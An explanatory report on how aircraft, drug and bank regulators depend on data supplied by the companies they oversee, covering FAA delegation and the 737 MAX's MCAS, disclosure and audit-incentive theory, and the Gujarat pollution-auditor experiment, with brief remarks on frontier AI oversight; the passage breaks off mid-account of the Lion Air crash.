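# Regulators' reliance on industry-supplied technical data in aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, and the lessons for frontier AI

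## Why regulators use data from the companies they regulate

Regulators of aircraft, medicines and banks judge safety largely from industry-supplied data, meaning the test results, analyses and risk estimates that regulated companies produce. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. National supervisors oversee banks, following international standards written by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. None of these regulators tests products or measures risks on nearly the same scale as the industry it oversees.

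The most obvious reason is money. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, estimated that doing without company staff would require 10,000 more FAA employees and cost another $1.8 billion a year, according to AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019). His estimate may be too high, since he was defending the practice before critical senators.

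Expertise is scarce too. The people who best understand a new aircraft are usually the ones who designed it, and they work for the manufacturer. Some work is also too large for a supervisor to do by hand, such as setting banks' risk weights, the percentages that scale each asset by its estimated risk. In *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, Haldane (2013), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated that a large bank went from five risk weights to hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, when banks began to calculate their own.

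The law also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. According to FDA's *How Drugs are Developed and Approved*, a company that wants to sell a drug must test it and submit evidence that it is safe and effective. A bank that wants to use its own risk estimates must show its supervisor, at the outset and continuously afterwards, that it meets the Basel Committee's requirements. In aviation, the applicant must "show" compliance and the FAA must "find" it. This is sensible because a product stays off the market when the evidence is thin, and the company that stands to profit pays for the evidence needed to resolve the doubt. But the burden of proof determines only who produces the evidence, and the three industries differ a good deal in who checks it.

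Governments now depend in a similar way on frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models and employ many of the people best able to test them. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argued that governments tend to return to industry self-regulation because their technical and financial resources are limited, and that AI strengthens this tendency.

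### Aircraft: company employees make findings for the FAA

To get an aircraft design approved, a manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate. Over a programme that typically lasts three to five years, it supplies detailed analyses and builds a prototype. The FAA identifies the safety standards that apply and decides which compliance questions its own engineers will settle. People employed by the manufacturer settle the rest on the agency's behalf. This transfer of checking or approval work is called delegation. The FAA says it delegates routine tasks so that its own staff can concentrate on safety-critical and novel ones.

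Large manufacturers use the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which lets a company's own unit make certification findings for the agency. An engineer on the design team runs a test and writes up the result. A colleague in the ODA unit, also employed by the manufacturer, examines the result and finds that the design complies. The FAA then reviews the unit's work, giving more attention to the higher risks, and issues the certificate.

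The division of labour between regulator and company can change during a project. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. At a March 2019 hearing, whose record the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation published as *The State of Airline Safety* (2023), Elwell described such changes as normal. He said the FAA releases items to a company as it gains confidence in the company's expertise, and that it had done so with MCAS, the flight-control software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down without pilot input.

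Boeing was not unusual. Four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to FAA data cited by the House staff. That figure overstates how much control the FAA gave up if the few activities it keeps are the dangerous ones. The agency maintained, in testimony published by the US Department of Transportation, that it "makes all key decisions", but this defence depends on the FAA choosing the right decisions to keep.

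### How the FAA came to delegate

Delegation is older than the FAA. The agency's chronology begins in 1927, when the government appointed fifty doctors to examine pilots. Congress addressed the private sector's role in certification in a 1938 law, and the first engineers, factory inspectors and pilot examiners received delegated powers two years later. These designees, as the FAA calls them, were all individuals at first. The programme later expanded to include organisations, starting with aircraft manufacturers in 1956, then firms that modify aircraft in 1965 and repair firms in 1978. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 provided the legal basis. Each time the programme grew, the government promised faster service and lower government costs in the official notice.

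Congress had doubts well before the 737 MAX. In 1973 Representative Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves" and asked for exceptionally critical oversight. The FAA's administrator replied that the Act recognised a practical necessity. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said the problems that had reached the board generally concerned how the FAA ran the programme, not the idea behind it. Nearly half a century later, staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure similarly found fundamental flaws in the "implementation and operation" of ODA.

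The FAA created ODA in October 2005 through a rule titled *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program*. The rule expanded the tasks that organisations could take on and made more organisations eligible. In it, the FAA also set end dates for the older organisational programmes and promised a more comprehensive, "systems-based" way of managing the companies involved. In 2009 the FAA closed the old programmes and appointed the first ODA holders.

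### Medicines: the sponsor runs the trials and the FDA reviews them

A drug's sponsor is the company that pays for and runs the drug's trials and applies for its approval. The sponsor starts with laboratory work and toxicity tests in several animal species. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug in people. At this stage, the agency checks that the trials will not expose participants to unreasonable risk and that participants will give informed consent.

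The sponsor then designs, funds and runs the trials. According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency generally expects two well-designed trials, so that the decision does not rest on chance or bias in one trial. One convincing trial may be enough when a disease is rare. A team of FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists reviews the data and the proposed label, and the agency approves the drug if its benefits outweigh its known risks. The FDA does limited research but does not test the drugs itself.

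The FDA routinely receives more detailed data than most foreign drug regulators. For *From FDA to MHRA*, an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ*, Demasi (2022) asked six leading regulators what data they receive. Of the six, only the FDA and Japan's agency routinely obtain individual patient records, which allow reviewers to redo the sponsor's calculations. The others rely mainly on summaries prepared by the sponsor, although they can ask for more. Australia's regulator acknowledged that it had not seen the source data from the covid-19 vaccine trials. Even with patient records, a reviewer cannot recover an outcome that nobody recorded or lengthen a trial that ended too soon.

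### Banks: the bank's own model feeds the capital rule

Bank capital absorbs losses before a bank fails to pay its creditors. Under the first Basel Accord, in 1988, regulators set the risk weights that determined how much capital a bank needed. An amendment in 1996 and then the Basel II agreement of 2004 let banks instead use their own statistical models of their risks, called internal models.

To set the capital required for a loan, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower will owe at that point and what share of the debt it will fail to recover. A formula fixed by the Basel Committee turns these estimates into required capital. Supervisors must approve a bank's use of the approach, but the bank produces the estimates, and lower estimates reduce the capital it must hold. The Committee's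 *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise capital, because doing so frees money for profitable investment.

The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) still allows approved banks to rely on their own estimates and keeps them responsible for validating their own rating systems. Under the "use test", a bank must also use the same estimates in its own business, for instance when approving and pricing loans. Otherwise it would have an incentive to keep the numbers it gives the supervisor low. Haldane criticised the system as a whole, arguing that once a supervisor had approved a model, the bank was in essence marking its own exams.

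| | Who produces the data | Who analyses them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft designs (US) | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; then its ODA unit for delegated tasks and FAA staff for the rest | ODA unit on delegated findings; FAA on the type certificate |
| Medicines (US) | Sponsor | Sponsor; then FDA reviewers, with patient-level data | FDA |
| Bank capital (internal models) | Bank | Bank, which also validates its own model; supervisor reviews | Supervisor on use of the model; the bank's estimates then drive the capital figure |

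### How the data can mislead

In all three cases the company knows more about its product than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry. As a result, the company's data can mislead the regulator through error, selective emphasis, a favourable choice of method, or concealment. It helps to distinguish these because a safeguard (any rule or practice meant to keep the data accurate, or to limit the harm when they are not) may work against one but not another.

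An error in a company's data misleads the company as well as the regulator. In January 2013, lithium batteries on Boeing's 787 caught fire twice, and the worldwide grounding that followed lasted three and a half months. According to staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire in its safety assessment. The FAA missed this gap in its review.

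A company can mislead a regulator through selective emphasis without reporting a false number. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its sponsor compares treated and untreated patients in twenty separate subgroups, each with the usual 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one apparently significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If a summary leads with one such subgroup and leaves the other nineteen for an appendix, each statement is accurate, but the summary wrongly suggests that the drug works. This is why reviewers distrust post hoc analyses, which someone chose after seeing the trial data.

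The choice of method matters most where several methods are defensible. Haldane reported that the Basel Committee had banks run their models on identical portfolios. For one portfolio, one bank's model produced a capital requirement of $1 and another's produced one of more than $1,000. This spread shows how much freedom a bank had to choose a model for the result it gave, though it does not prove that any bank did so, since honest modellers also disagree.

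Concealment means holding back something that the regulator would want to know. The House staff concluded that Boeing had in several cases tried to withhold critical information from regulators, airlines and pilots. They also found less clear-cut cases, in which Boeing employees who acted for the FAA raised safety concerns inside the company but did not pass them to the agency, and no rule required them to. A diligent reviewer may catch a mistake or a slanted summary by working through the file, but a fact left out of the file is much harder to catch, and adding reviewers will not necessarily help.

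### When the regulator is the problem

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It is a different problem from information asymmetry, because a regulator can lack information while still serving the public, and a captured regulator can make bad decisions even when it has the facts. The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who blamed capture for the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing, described cases of the second kind, in which senior FAA managers overrode the agency's own technical experts on a rudder cable in the 737 MAX and on lightning protection in the 787.

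Critics of drug regulators point instead to the regulators' funding and the jobs their leaders take afterwards. Demasi found that industry fees supplied 65 per cent of the FDA's budget for human drugs and 96 per cent of the Australian regulator's budget, and that nine of ten past FDA commissioners between 2006 and 2019 later took roles linked with pharmaceutical companies. The Australian agency denied any conflict of interest and noted that legislation prescribes its fees. Such figures establish a motive, but to establish capture, critics also need to identify decisions that the evidence before the regulator did not support.

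### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on this reliance, and each has limits. Theory can show what a company would gain by misreporting under stated incentives, but not whether real companies do it. A field experiment changes one thing at random, such as who pays an auditor, so researchers can attribute the result to that change, though perhaps only for that industry and place. Official investigators can compel or obtain internal records (the House staff received an estimated 600,000 pages) and reconstruct who knew what. But they usually start from a disaster, and a single case cannot give a rate, so the 737 MAX files do not show how many other delegated findings were sound. Statistical studies cover many cases and can give rates, but a correlation may not show cause. Elwell told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that US airlines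 had suffered one passenger death in ten years and over 90 million flights. That record is impressive, but it cannot separate the effect of delegation from that of better training or equipment. Surveillance data, gathered once a product is in use, can reveal harms that the tests missed, if somebody notices and reports them. Surveys of staff record the pressure that people say they feel, but cannot by themselves establish that it changed a decision.

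## Theory and field experiments on self-reported and audited data

Under some conditions, a regulator that relies on a company's data need not worry about what the company leaves out. Economists developed this argument for sellers and buyers, but it applies equally well to a company seeking approval. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a merchant who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The merchant knows how many apples are in a box and may keep quiet, but cannot get away with lying, because anyone can count the apples after the sale.

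Suppose a merchant labels a box "at least six". Buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six items, because a merchant with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the merchant does best by stating the true number. A ban on lying is therefore enough to make merchants disclose the number, without a law requiring it.

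In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a seller who holds several pieces of data, and noted that the seller could be a regulated firm and the buyer its regulator. The burden of proof in drug approval works much like the buyers' suspicion, since a sponsor that submits no evidence of benefit gets no approval.

### Where the disclosure argument fails

The argument applies only to claims that somebody can easily check. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone with a scale can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers. A bank's estimate that a borrower has a 1 per cent chance of default is closer to the doctor's claim, because neither a default nor a repayment proves it wrong. For such cases, Grossman proposed a warranty. A buyer who cannot judge how well a factory built a car can still see whether it breaks down,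 so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns reveals that the car is poorly built. A warranty works only if the seller can still pay when the car breaks down.

The regulator must also know that the company has the information. Suppose buyers think that half of all merchants never counted their apples, and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. An unlabelled box might then come from a merchant who does not know how many apples it holds. Buyers should therefore value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples, and merchants who have counted fewer than that will keep quiet, so one with five apples is paid for 41. Regulators are in the same position as these buyers whenever they cannot tell whether a company ran a test, or whether one of its engineers raised a concern.

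Limited time and attention also restrict what a regulator can learn from a company's data. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. If a company has ten test results and the regulator can study only three, the company submits the best three. A sensible regulator infers that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three it saw, but it cannot tell whether they are mediocre or terrible.

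A company also cannot disclose what it does not know. Boeing could not have disclosed the most severe effects of a 787 battery fire if it had never considered them. A company that fears a test's result may prefer not to run the test, and can then truthfully say that it has nothing to report.

Finally, the regulator has to act on its suspicions. If refusing approval would ground a fleet or deny patients their only treatment, the company may reasonably expect the regulator to give it the benefit of the doubt, so it again risks little by staying silent.

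### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a claim cheap talk when nobody can verify it and the speaker loses nothing by making it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can convey some information, but that it conveys less as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

Suppose, for example, that a product's safety is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator wants the permitted level of use to equal the product's safety, while the company always wants it to be 0.1 higher. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would overstate each one by 0.1, so the regulator cannot rely on them. The most the company can credibly convey is whether safety is above or below 0.3. The regulator would then permit 0.15, the middle of the lower range, after a "low" report and 0.65 after a "high" one. A company whose product is exactly at 0.3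 wants 0.4, which is halfway between these levels, so it has no preference between the two reports. Companies with safer products prefer to report "high" and the rest prefer to report "low", so all of them report truthfully. If the company wanted 0.25 more instead of 0.1, it could credibly convey nothing.

A regulator should give no weight to uncheckable assurances from an applicant that wants approval whatever the truth. But Jullien and Park (2020), in *Communication, Feedbacks and Repeated Moral Hazard with Short-lived Buyers*, showed that a seller's claims about quality can become informative if they enter a public track record, where later buyers can compare them with what the seller delivered. This should work better for a firm that makes many small claims than for one whose worst mistakes would show up once in twenty years.

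### How large a penalty has to be

Since regulators cannot check everything, they check some things and punish the misreporting they find. A company that cares only about its average profit will shade a report when

gain > (chance of audit) × (chance that an audit detects the shading) × (penalty).

Suppose a company gains $10 million by shading a report, the regulator audits one report in ten, and an audit catches the problem half the time. The company then has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter it. The penalty counts everything the company loses when caught, including its reputation and the gain itself. A penalty of $50 million would leave the company $7.5 million ahead on average. If the regulator audited four reports in ten instead, the required penalty would fall to $50 million.

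The formula shows where deterrence is likely to fail. A company worth $100 million cannot pay a $200 million penalty. A manager who collects a bonus this year may have left before the regulator imposes the penalty. If the company picked the most flattering of several defensible methods, the chance of detection may be close to zero however many audits the regulator carries out, because an auditor who repeats the work will find nothing false. The formula also doesn't apply to honest mistakes.

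Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, applied similar reasoning to banks' trading risks. In Sizova's model, a bank pays a penalty if its investment fails, and the penalty is larger the lower the risk it reported. If the chance of failure is 5 per cent, the regulator needs $20 of extra penalty to offset each dollar that the bank gains by understating its risk. Smaller penalties are enough for banks that dislike risk. In practice, regulators can require up to a third more capital and may also order the bank to revise its risk model. Using data on 17 banks, Sizova concluded that these penalties are too weak to deter misreporting and would make sense only if banks feared risk more than they do.

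### Banks that choose among risk models

The problem becomes harder when a bank can choose the model that produces its risk estimate. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) describes a bank that knows which of several plausible models is right and a regulator that does not. The optimistic models let the bank hold less capital and lend more. The regulator can penalise the bank if its losses were very unlikely under the model it reported. In principle this solves the problem completely, because large losses are very unlikely under an optimistic model and would therefore trigger the penalty.

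Regulators have used a version of this penalty for trading risks since 1996. Banks forecast those risks one day ahead, so a supervisor soon has hundreds of forecasts to compare with results. Credit models are much harder to test, because they typically forecast a year ahead and there are few data to check them against.

The main difficulty in Colliard's analysis arises when models give similar estimates of ordinary losses and differ only on disasters. One model might put the chance of a ruinous loss at 1 per cent a year, and another at 0.1 per cent. A bank's chance of getting through ten years without such a loss is 90 per cent under the first model and 99 per cent under the second. The supervisor therefore learns almost nothing from ten years without a ruinous loss about which model is right. If the loss occurs, the supervisor learns something, but the bank is then bankrupt and cannot pay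 a penalty.

The remedies are awkward. A government could promise to rescue failing banks that had reported cautious models and let the others fail. This would restore the incentive to be honest if banks believed the government would keep its promise in a crisis. Otherwise, the regulator must either require so much capital that even a bank with terrible losses has something left to lose, or reward banks for reporting cautious models. Where the regulator cannot impose penalties, Colliard advises making required capital depend less on what the bank reports.

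Haldane was among those calling for simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total exposure and ignores estimated risk. Colliard argued that adding a leverage ratio could backfire. It would bind on the safest banks, which would lend less, and interest rates would rise. Riskier banks would then have more to gain from picking an optimistic model and lending more. This argument assumes that banks choose their models strategically, and Colliard accepted that a leverage ratio may well help if the errors are honest. The two explanations can be told apart when demand for loans rises, because strategic banks should then switch to more optimistic models, whereas honest errors should not respond to demand.

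The published version, Colliard (2019), added a supervisor who can audit models at a cost. To save on audits, the supervisor makes capital less sensitive to risk than would otherwise be ideal. A national supervisor whose preferred capital levels differ from those set internationally may also choose to tolerate biased models. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, found evidence that fits this. After Europe created a central supervisor for banks, the banks it supervised had to hold more capital against loans to the same firm than banks under local supervisors did. Local supervisors had also favoured larger banks. However, the banks' risk models became less informative under central supervision.

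### Sponsors that choose when to stop testing

A company can influence a regulator's decision even when every result is true and public. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a drug company that pays for research and profits from approval whether or not the drug works. Results arrive gradually and everyone sees them, but the company decides when to stop the research.

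Suppose that approving a good drug brings patients a benefit of 1 and approving a bad one does harm of 4. Approval breaks even when the drug has an 80 per cent chance of being good, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. If the regulator can only approve or reject the drug on the evidence the company brings, the company stops its research once the evidence puts that chance at 80 per cent. More research would cost money and could only put the approval at risk. One approved drug in five is therefore bad, and its harm cancels out the benefit of the other four, leaving patients no better off, on average, than if the regulator had approved nothing.

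In the extreme case, research is free and nobody minds waiting. If 40 of every 100 candidate drugs are good, the company then gets 50 approved, made up of all 40 good ones and 10 of the 60 bad ones.

A regulator that can send the company back for more evidence will ask for more than the break-even amount. But a higher standard makes companies give up sooner on drugs with disappointing early results, including some good drugs. Henry and Ottaviani showed that both the regulator and the company do better if the regulator commits, before the research starts, to a standard somewhat lower than the one it would be tempted to insist on later. They suggest that the FDA has worked roughly this way since Congress strengthened its powers in 1962.

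Their results show, however, that when trials are expensive or delay is costly, society can do better if the company keeps more control, because a regulator that does not pay for research tends to demand too much of it. The conclusions still hold if only the company sees the results, provided that it can prove what it discloses and the regulator can see how long the research lasted. Otherwise a company could keep testing until it had a lucky run, then submit only that run.

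### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best direct evidence on whether better incentives make people report data more honestly comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But control plants that reported a payment paid an average of about $480 per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors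 were evidently not taking all the measurements. The law treated the reports as verified evidence, but they had become cheap talk. The regulator considered them useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them, much as Crawford and Sobel's model would predict.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

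- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
- A common pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 per plant, enough to cover the real cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
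- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, to compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. Re-measurement put the figure at 59 per cent. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The new system reduced this clustering a great deal but did not end it:

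| Share of particulate readings just under the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found on re-measurement | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

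Plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

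The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. Honest data changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

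The reform did not get every plant to submit an audit. In each year, between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants in each group submitted none, even though the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Plants usually said that the requirement did not apply to them. In Grossman's market, buyers would have assumed that these plants were the worst polluters, and there are signs that some of them were, at least under the old system.

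### Which changes mattered, and where else they might work

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent numbers if no one repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not assigned at random.

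There are some clues about the effects of the individual parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the start of that year. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges re-measured one of their clients there, which suggests that the checks mattered in their own right. Similarly, an earlier study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which Duflo and colleagues cite, found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

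The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on reducing pollution, and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they called these figures tentative. They also warned that two years may be too short a test, since the people doing the re-measuring might eventually collude with the auditors.

The result should carry over best to data that someone else can quickly re-measure. In Gujarat, a second team could go to the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later and check the first reading fairly well. In the inspection formula, the chance of an audit was 20 per cent and the chance of detecting a badly false reading was high. Checking a drug trial this way would require another trial, and nobody can re-measure a bank's chance of failure. Paying auditors for accuracy is also difficult if the truth emerges only after years or experts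 disagree about it.

Random assignment and payment from a common pool do not depend on re-measurement in the same way, because they remove the auditor's reason to please the client whatever the auditor is judging. Some evidence from credit ratings, which are matters of judgement, supports this. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Complicated work does raise a problem that Gujarat's auditors did not face, because a financial auditor may need a long time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggested assigning auditors to such clients for more than a year at a time, though this would also give the auditor time to grow close to the client.

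## Official investigations: what the FAA was told about the 737 MAX

In Gujarat, the researchers learned what the auditors had left out by measuring the pollution again. Investigators could not do the same after the two 737 MAX crashes, so they had to work out from documents and interviews what Boeing had told the FAA and which part of the agency it had told.

The FAA itself convened the first of the three main inquiries, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which brought together specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its findings appear in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which houses the FAA, then published a detailed timeline of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) and an audit in 2021. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure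 completed their investigation between those two reports. The inquiries agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over whom to blame.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them in a different position, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling rules in tight, high-speed turns without a correction, which Boeing made with software called MCAS.

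MCAS was software that moved the horizontal stabilizer, a tail surface that pitches the aircraft up or down. It did so when a sensor on the fuselage indicated a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in ordinary flight.

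During flight testing in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wing loses lift. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this case. Because control surfaces have less effect at low speed, it also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation, from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5 degrees.

The change made the aircraft depend much more on how fast a pilot reacted. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved just over 1 degree, an amount the pilot could easily correct. The original limit would have stopped MCAS after about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond, but the new one let it run for about nine. MCAS could also start again after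 the pilot had corrected it, and on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

The four-second figure came from the FAA's guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which fault is coming. The review team found no studies that supported the figure and traced the three-second part to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even when the pilots expected the fault.

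Boeing also calculated the risk in a way that made the safety requirement easier to meet. It classed the relevant MCAS failure as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", so the failure had to be rarer than one in 10 million flight hours. Boeing then factored in the chance, which it put at 1 in 1,000, that the aircraft would be flying in conditions where the failure was hazardous. This meant MCAS could fail once in 10,000 hours and still pass, because 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 is one in 10 million. The review team said this was not a standard industry approach, since the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. However, the calculation was available for a reviewer to question, unlike some of the information discussed below.

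### What Boeing told the FAA before certification

Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA in 2012. At a technical meeting that May, it showed officials 482 slides with two lines of text about MCAS, according to a Bloomberg account of the Inspector General's timeline in Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented the software as a minor modification to an existing system that would work only at higher speeds. This fairly described its range at the time, since the low-speed version did not yet exist. But the Inspector General found that the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's early information when it decided which parts of the aircraft to examine, as quoted in Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*.

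In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed on how to describe MCAS to outsiders. According to the minutes of their meeting, they worried that calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to avoid the name outside the company and to call the software an addition to speed trim, a system that earlier 737s already had. They also planned to make an upcoming presentation to European regulators match this description. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the two Democrats who led the House investigation, later sent the minutes to the Inspector General.

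Boeing's worry about training was commercial, because it wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the new model without simulator time, which is expensive for airlines. Southwest Airlines, a key early customer, had demanded this, according to *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, a Seattle Times article carried by The Columbian. A new function that pilots had to learn about would have put that goal at risk.

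In one analysis, Boeing's engineers concluded that an angle-of-attack sensor failure could be catastrophic but was acceptable because it was so unlikely. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document, so the FAA neither received it nor had to approve it.

After making MCAS more powerful in 2016, Boeing revised its hazard assessment and concluded that a false activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react, because the pilot could not regain control. A Boeing document from March 2016, cited by the House staff, records that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and did not send the FAA the revised assessment or the simulator result. The House staff called this inexcusable,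 but they accepted that no rule had required Boeing to share the simulator result and argued for such a rule.

Shortly after the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of pilot manuals and training materials. The official who agreed thought that MCAS still worked as Boeing had originally designed it. If pilots had known about MCAS, some might have recognised what was happening to them, though the fault itself would have been just as dangerous.

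FAA pilots flying the aircraft in the summer of 2016 knew that MCAS now worked at low speed. Boeing also mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but minimised its significance, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), which reports on the Inspector General's second inquiry. But the certification engineers, who decided whether the safety assessment was adequate, and the staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. This divide within the FAA, also reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), is the most important finding in the timeline.

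The FAA at first reserved the review of the MCAS safety documents for its own staff, but delegated it to Boeing late in the project. The engineer who recommended the delegation had reviewed the system safety assessment, and told the Inspector General that he had not known MCAS had been made more powerful. By the time the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, it had delegated all 91 certification plans to Boeing.

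Boeing employees acting for the FAA kept some concerns within the company. Two of these, from 2016, were about MCAS activating repeatedly and about how faulty sensor data would affect it. Colleagues dismissed these two concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and the two problems later combined in both crashes.

Boeing's silence about a faulty cockpit alert is easier to judge, because the company knew about the fault. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that it did not work on more than 80 per cent of 737 MAX aircraft. The company decided to wait about three years to fix it, a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed, and the company kept delivering aircraft. It did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash. The FAA's Daniel Elwell later explained that safety rules did not require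 the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to install a working one on every aircraft.

### Why the fleet kept flying after the first crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, the same aircraft had suffered the same fault on another flight. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what was wrong and told the crew to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn about them.

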